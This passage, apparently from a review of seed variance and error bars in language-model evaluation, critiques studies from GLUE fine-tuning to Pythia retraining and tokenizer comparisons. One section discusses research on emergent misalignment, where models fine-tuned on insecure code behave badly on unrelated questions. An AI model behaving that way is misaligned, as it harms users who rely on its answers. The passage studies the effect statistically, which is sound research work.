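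In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on images and video, mostly from fixed cameras in places like warehouses and roads. They ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.42 points on five tasks. Bootstrap intervals over test items were much wider. On event verification, where the model decides whether something such as a collision happened, it scored 59.4 ± 7.6, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.31. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the choice of test items is the main source of uncertainty.

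Both papers correctly report what they measured, but they use "seed variance" for two different things. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained new weights for each seed. Bhat and colleagues reran one fixed set of weights with greedy decoding, so the seed could change almost nothing, and they say they expected little variation. It would be a serious mistake to read 0.31 points as the effect of retraining Qwen3-VL-8B.

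Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, to compare recipes with 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Neither was feasible for them. They trust only one difference between recipes, a gap of 6.9 points estimated from 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008 in a permutation test).

Other properties of the Greek models varied much less between seeds. With all three seeds, the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek, and its length was 132, 148 and 152 words. The length is better evidence of stability, because the Greek share was at its maximum and had little room to vary.

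### Fine-tuning seeds on standard tasks

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks such as RTE and MRPC. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 of these tasks. The table shows six of them. The last column is the share of questions on which two runs gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs of runs.

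| Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 363,846 | 92.02 | 0.07 | 96.0% |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 67,349 | 95.73 | 0.71 | 98.1% |
| RTE, GLUE version | 2,490 | 84.04 | 0.47 | 92.8% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 2,500 | 69.60 | 18.22 | 71.8% |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 27,243 | 79.01 | 12.21 | 76.2% |
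| COPA (causes and effects) | 400 | 73.20 | 12.83 | 67.6% |

Zhou, Savova and Wang call the fourth column the variance, but their formula takes a square root, and they call the same numbers standard deviations in their appendix. The 18.22 is therefore already in accuracy points. The formula also divides by five instead of four, and the usual sample standard deviation would be 20.4.

The two versions of RTE are the most informative rows because the task and the number of training examples are practically the same, yet one standard deviation is almost 40 times the other. The cause may be the learning rate, which was twice as high on the SuperGLUE version, since a high learning rate is a common reason for fine-tuning to fail. Three successful runs at about 85% and two failed runs at about 47%, close to guessing, would give nearly the reported mean and standard deviation. The spread depends on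 the training recipe as much as on the model or the task, as it did with the published COGS code.

Individual answers can also vary between runs even when the overall score is stable. On QQP, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but any two runs disagreed on about 4% of the 40,430 test questions, or roughly 1,600. These disagreements matter to people whose questions are affected, even though they don't change a ranking.

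Zhou, Savova and Wang report that two runs both answered correctly on only 52.3% of MRPC questions. That figure can't be right. Each run was correct on about 90.3% of the questions, so both must have been correct on at least 80.7%. Their more useful finding, from checking the folklore about seed 42, is that no seed was consistently best across tasks.

Five seeds is a small sample when some runs fail. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* reports results for 100 seeds per model on three classification tasks, and a bootstrap over the test items for one trained copy of each model. The table shows F1 and standard deviations, in points, for classifying financial news by sentiment. A random forest is an older method that combines many decision trees.

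| Model | One trained copy, bootstrap over test items | 100 trainings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 96 ± 0.6 | 96 ± 0.1 |
| BERT | 96 ± 0.6 | 83 ± 11.1 |
| RoBERTa | 78 ± 1.3 | 76 ± 17.9 |
| XLNet | 54 ± 1.4 | 67 ± 20.9 |

The bootstrap gives a precise estimate of how good one trained copy of BERT is, but that copy scored high by chance. Other copies trained with the same recipe would score 13 points lower on average. For the random forest, the two methods give matching scores, and training adds almost no variation.

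The neural networks also varied in stability. On yes/no questions, T5 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while BART's was 21.0. Across the three tasks, eight of the eleven combinations of neural network and task had a standard deviation above 7.5 points in F1. The published claims behind the study include leads of 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7 points.

The study's conclusion that such results are "effectively unknown" is true of a single run but too strong for the mean over many runs, because the mean of XLNet's 100 runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

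### Repeating the pretraining

Pythia is a family of openly released language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained nine more copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size with the original. Each new copy used a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and how documents were packed into training batches. The training text contained 300 billion tokens.

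Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was largely consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, whose training loss also jumped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues identified these two by looking for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size on any of four tasks. About five of the 200 scores would fall outside that range by chance, so the jumps in loss are better evidence than the scores that something went wrong. Fifty runs are too few to show whether larger models fail this way more often.

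Individual answers varied more than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The κ between seeds settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so two seeds with a κ of 0.5 pick the same option about 62% of the time.

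They also trained small classifiers on the models' internal representations for part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition, dependency parsing and four other tasks. The representations were similar across seeds.

Earlier projects, including the 25 MultiBERTs, had also repeated pretraining. The largest models that van der Wal and colleagues mention from these projects are ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters each, which are not public.

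Repeating every run is rarely necessary. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, compared 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, by training a model of 1.27 billion parameters with each. They repeated the training with new seeds for only five of the tokenizers and pooled the results. The usual formula for pooling is

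pooled standard deviation = √( sum of (n − 1) × s² / sum of (n − 1) )

where n is the number of runs for one tokenizer and s is their standard deviation. The five tokenizers gave seven degrees of freedom, so this took 12 runs in total.

The measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode one byte of text (lower is better). Averaged over 31 languages, the seed standard deviation was 0.0012. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and Meister and colleagues count a difference as real if it is at least twice that, or 2√2 (about 2.83) seed standard deviations.

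Replacing the most common algorithm for building a vocabulary with UnigramLM raised the average by 0.0323, or 27 times the standard deviation across seeds. Replacing GPT-4o's rule for pre-splitting text with Claude's raised it by 0.0014, or 1.2 times the standard deviation, which is within the noise.

The threshold is slightly too lenient. With seven degrees of freedom, the multiplier should be 2.36 instead of 2, which raises the threshold to about 3.34 seed standard deviations. Two of the differences that Meister and colleagues count as real, at 3.08 and 3.22, fall just short of it. For single languages they use a much looser rule, treating any difference above one seed standard deviation as larger than seed variation. Two runs with the same tokenizer would differ by that much about 48% of the time.

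The same replicates are newer evidence that scores vary more on unfamiliar text. The seed standard deviation for a single language was 0.0023 over the 31 languages in the training data. It was 0.0146, about six times as large, over a set of 214 languages, most of which the models had not trained on. Even among the 31, languages with less training text varied more (rank correlation −0.61). Some of the increase may be due to scale, since a model that predicts a language badly has a higher score with more room to vary. The seed changed only the starting weights, not the data order, so these standard deviations are probably a little low.

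### Equal on the training task, different outside it

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* provides the clearest recent case of fine-tuned models that perform similarly on the task they were tuned on but differently elsewhere. The researchers pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appear only as codes, so a model has to work out the map from the statements. The models differed only in their seed, and their final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other.

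They then fine-tuned every model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On new examples of that kind, the median model got 89% right. On examples that mixed the two regions, the models got between 7% and 50% right, and 216 of the 278 scored no higher than the range the researchers treat as failure to generalise.

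Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on the training task helped much in identifying the models that generalised well. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15 best generalisers, and a random 27 would have included one or two. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, only the borderline ones changed much.

The same study includes real language models, the ten Pythia copies at each of two sizes. The researchers fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked the models for the person's country, which required combining the two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

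The differences seem to lie in the models' internal representations. Training the worst copy of the smaller Pythia model to imitate a strong copy's activations in a deep layer raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%. In the small city models, imitating a strong model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. These experiments used invented facts and small models, and the researchers say it is unknown whether the result holds at a larger scale.

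*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers much larger models, with only two seeds each. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. It reports the alignment score of a version fine-tuned on secure code minus that of a version fine-tuned on insecure code, so a positive difference means the insecure code harmed alignment.

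| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Verdict in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect |

The verdicts depend on which p-values are below 0.05, which is a poor test of whether results differ between seeds. DeepSeek's two gaps are further apart than Llama-3.1's, yet only Llama-3.1 is labeled inconsistent. The last row is the best argument for a second seed, because a researcher who had used only seed 200 would have found that training on insecure code made the model significantly better behaved.

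### Which advice carries over from parsers and taggers

Paired tests such as the paired bootstrap and McNemar's test compare two language models on the same questions just as they compare two taggers. When each model gives several sampled answers per question, the bootstrap should resample questions and keep each question's answers together.

The distinction between a trained model and a learning approach applies here too, so a claim that a fine-tuning recipe, a data set or a tokenizer is better still requires several training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend retraining one configuration with new seeds before comparing recipes, and their own withdrawn conclusions support this advice. Where even that takes too much compute, the best compromise is Meister and colleagues' approach of repeating a few configurations and applying the pooled spread to the rest. This assumes that the other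 configurations are about equally stable, and the two versions of RTE show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

Trying 20 prompts on the test questions and publishing the best score biases the result upward, just as picking the best of many seeds does. Choosing the prompt on development questions avoids this bias.

Some advice on measuring run-to-run variation does not apply to large language models. Researchers cannot use random splits of the training and test data when the training text is secret and the model was pretrained only once. Fixing a seed does not guarantee the same answer each time from a model on a company's server.

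A fine-tuned constituency parser's F1 varies with its training seed, while a prompted language model's varies with the prompt and possibly between runs of the same prompt. A fair comparison of the two would average the parser over several training runs and the language model over several prompts, then resample the test sentences for both. Computing the "±" the same way for both systems would miss the main source of variation in at least one of them.

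### What an error bar on a leaderboard covers

An error bar beside a model's score on a leaderboard usually comes from resampling the test questions, so it doesn't reflect variation from prompt wording, decoding settings or updates to the model. Bhat and colleagues say this is true of their own intervals, and they also tuned the settings separately for each model. The error bar also leaves out variation between training runs, but that doesn't matter for comparing released models.

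The choice of test questions alone can make a ranking uncertain. In the *VANTAGE-Bench* paper, the top two of 17 models are Gemini 3.6 Flash, with an overall score of 69.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 68.0. Bhat and colleagues give an interval for each task but not for the overall score. If errors on different tasks are independent, combining the task intervals gives about ±1.3 points for each model's overall score and ±1.9 for the difference between them. The two scores differ by 1.5 points, so the models' order is uncertain. A paired bootstrap would probably narrow the interval for the difference, since both models answered the same questions.

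Intervals also differ greatly between tasks. The median interval was ±1.0 points on finding the object that a phrase describes, which has 3,276 items, and ±7.5 points on event verification, which has 163. A two-point lead is therefore meaningful on the first task but not on the second.

A score can also be a poor measure of ability even when its error bar is narrow. The 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2, another model on the list, scored 83.9 on locating objects, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 4.4 ± 0.9. Bhat and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the larger model's output format. Resampling the test images could not have revealed this, because the format was wrong on all of them.
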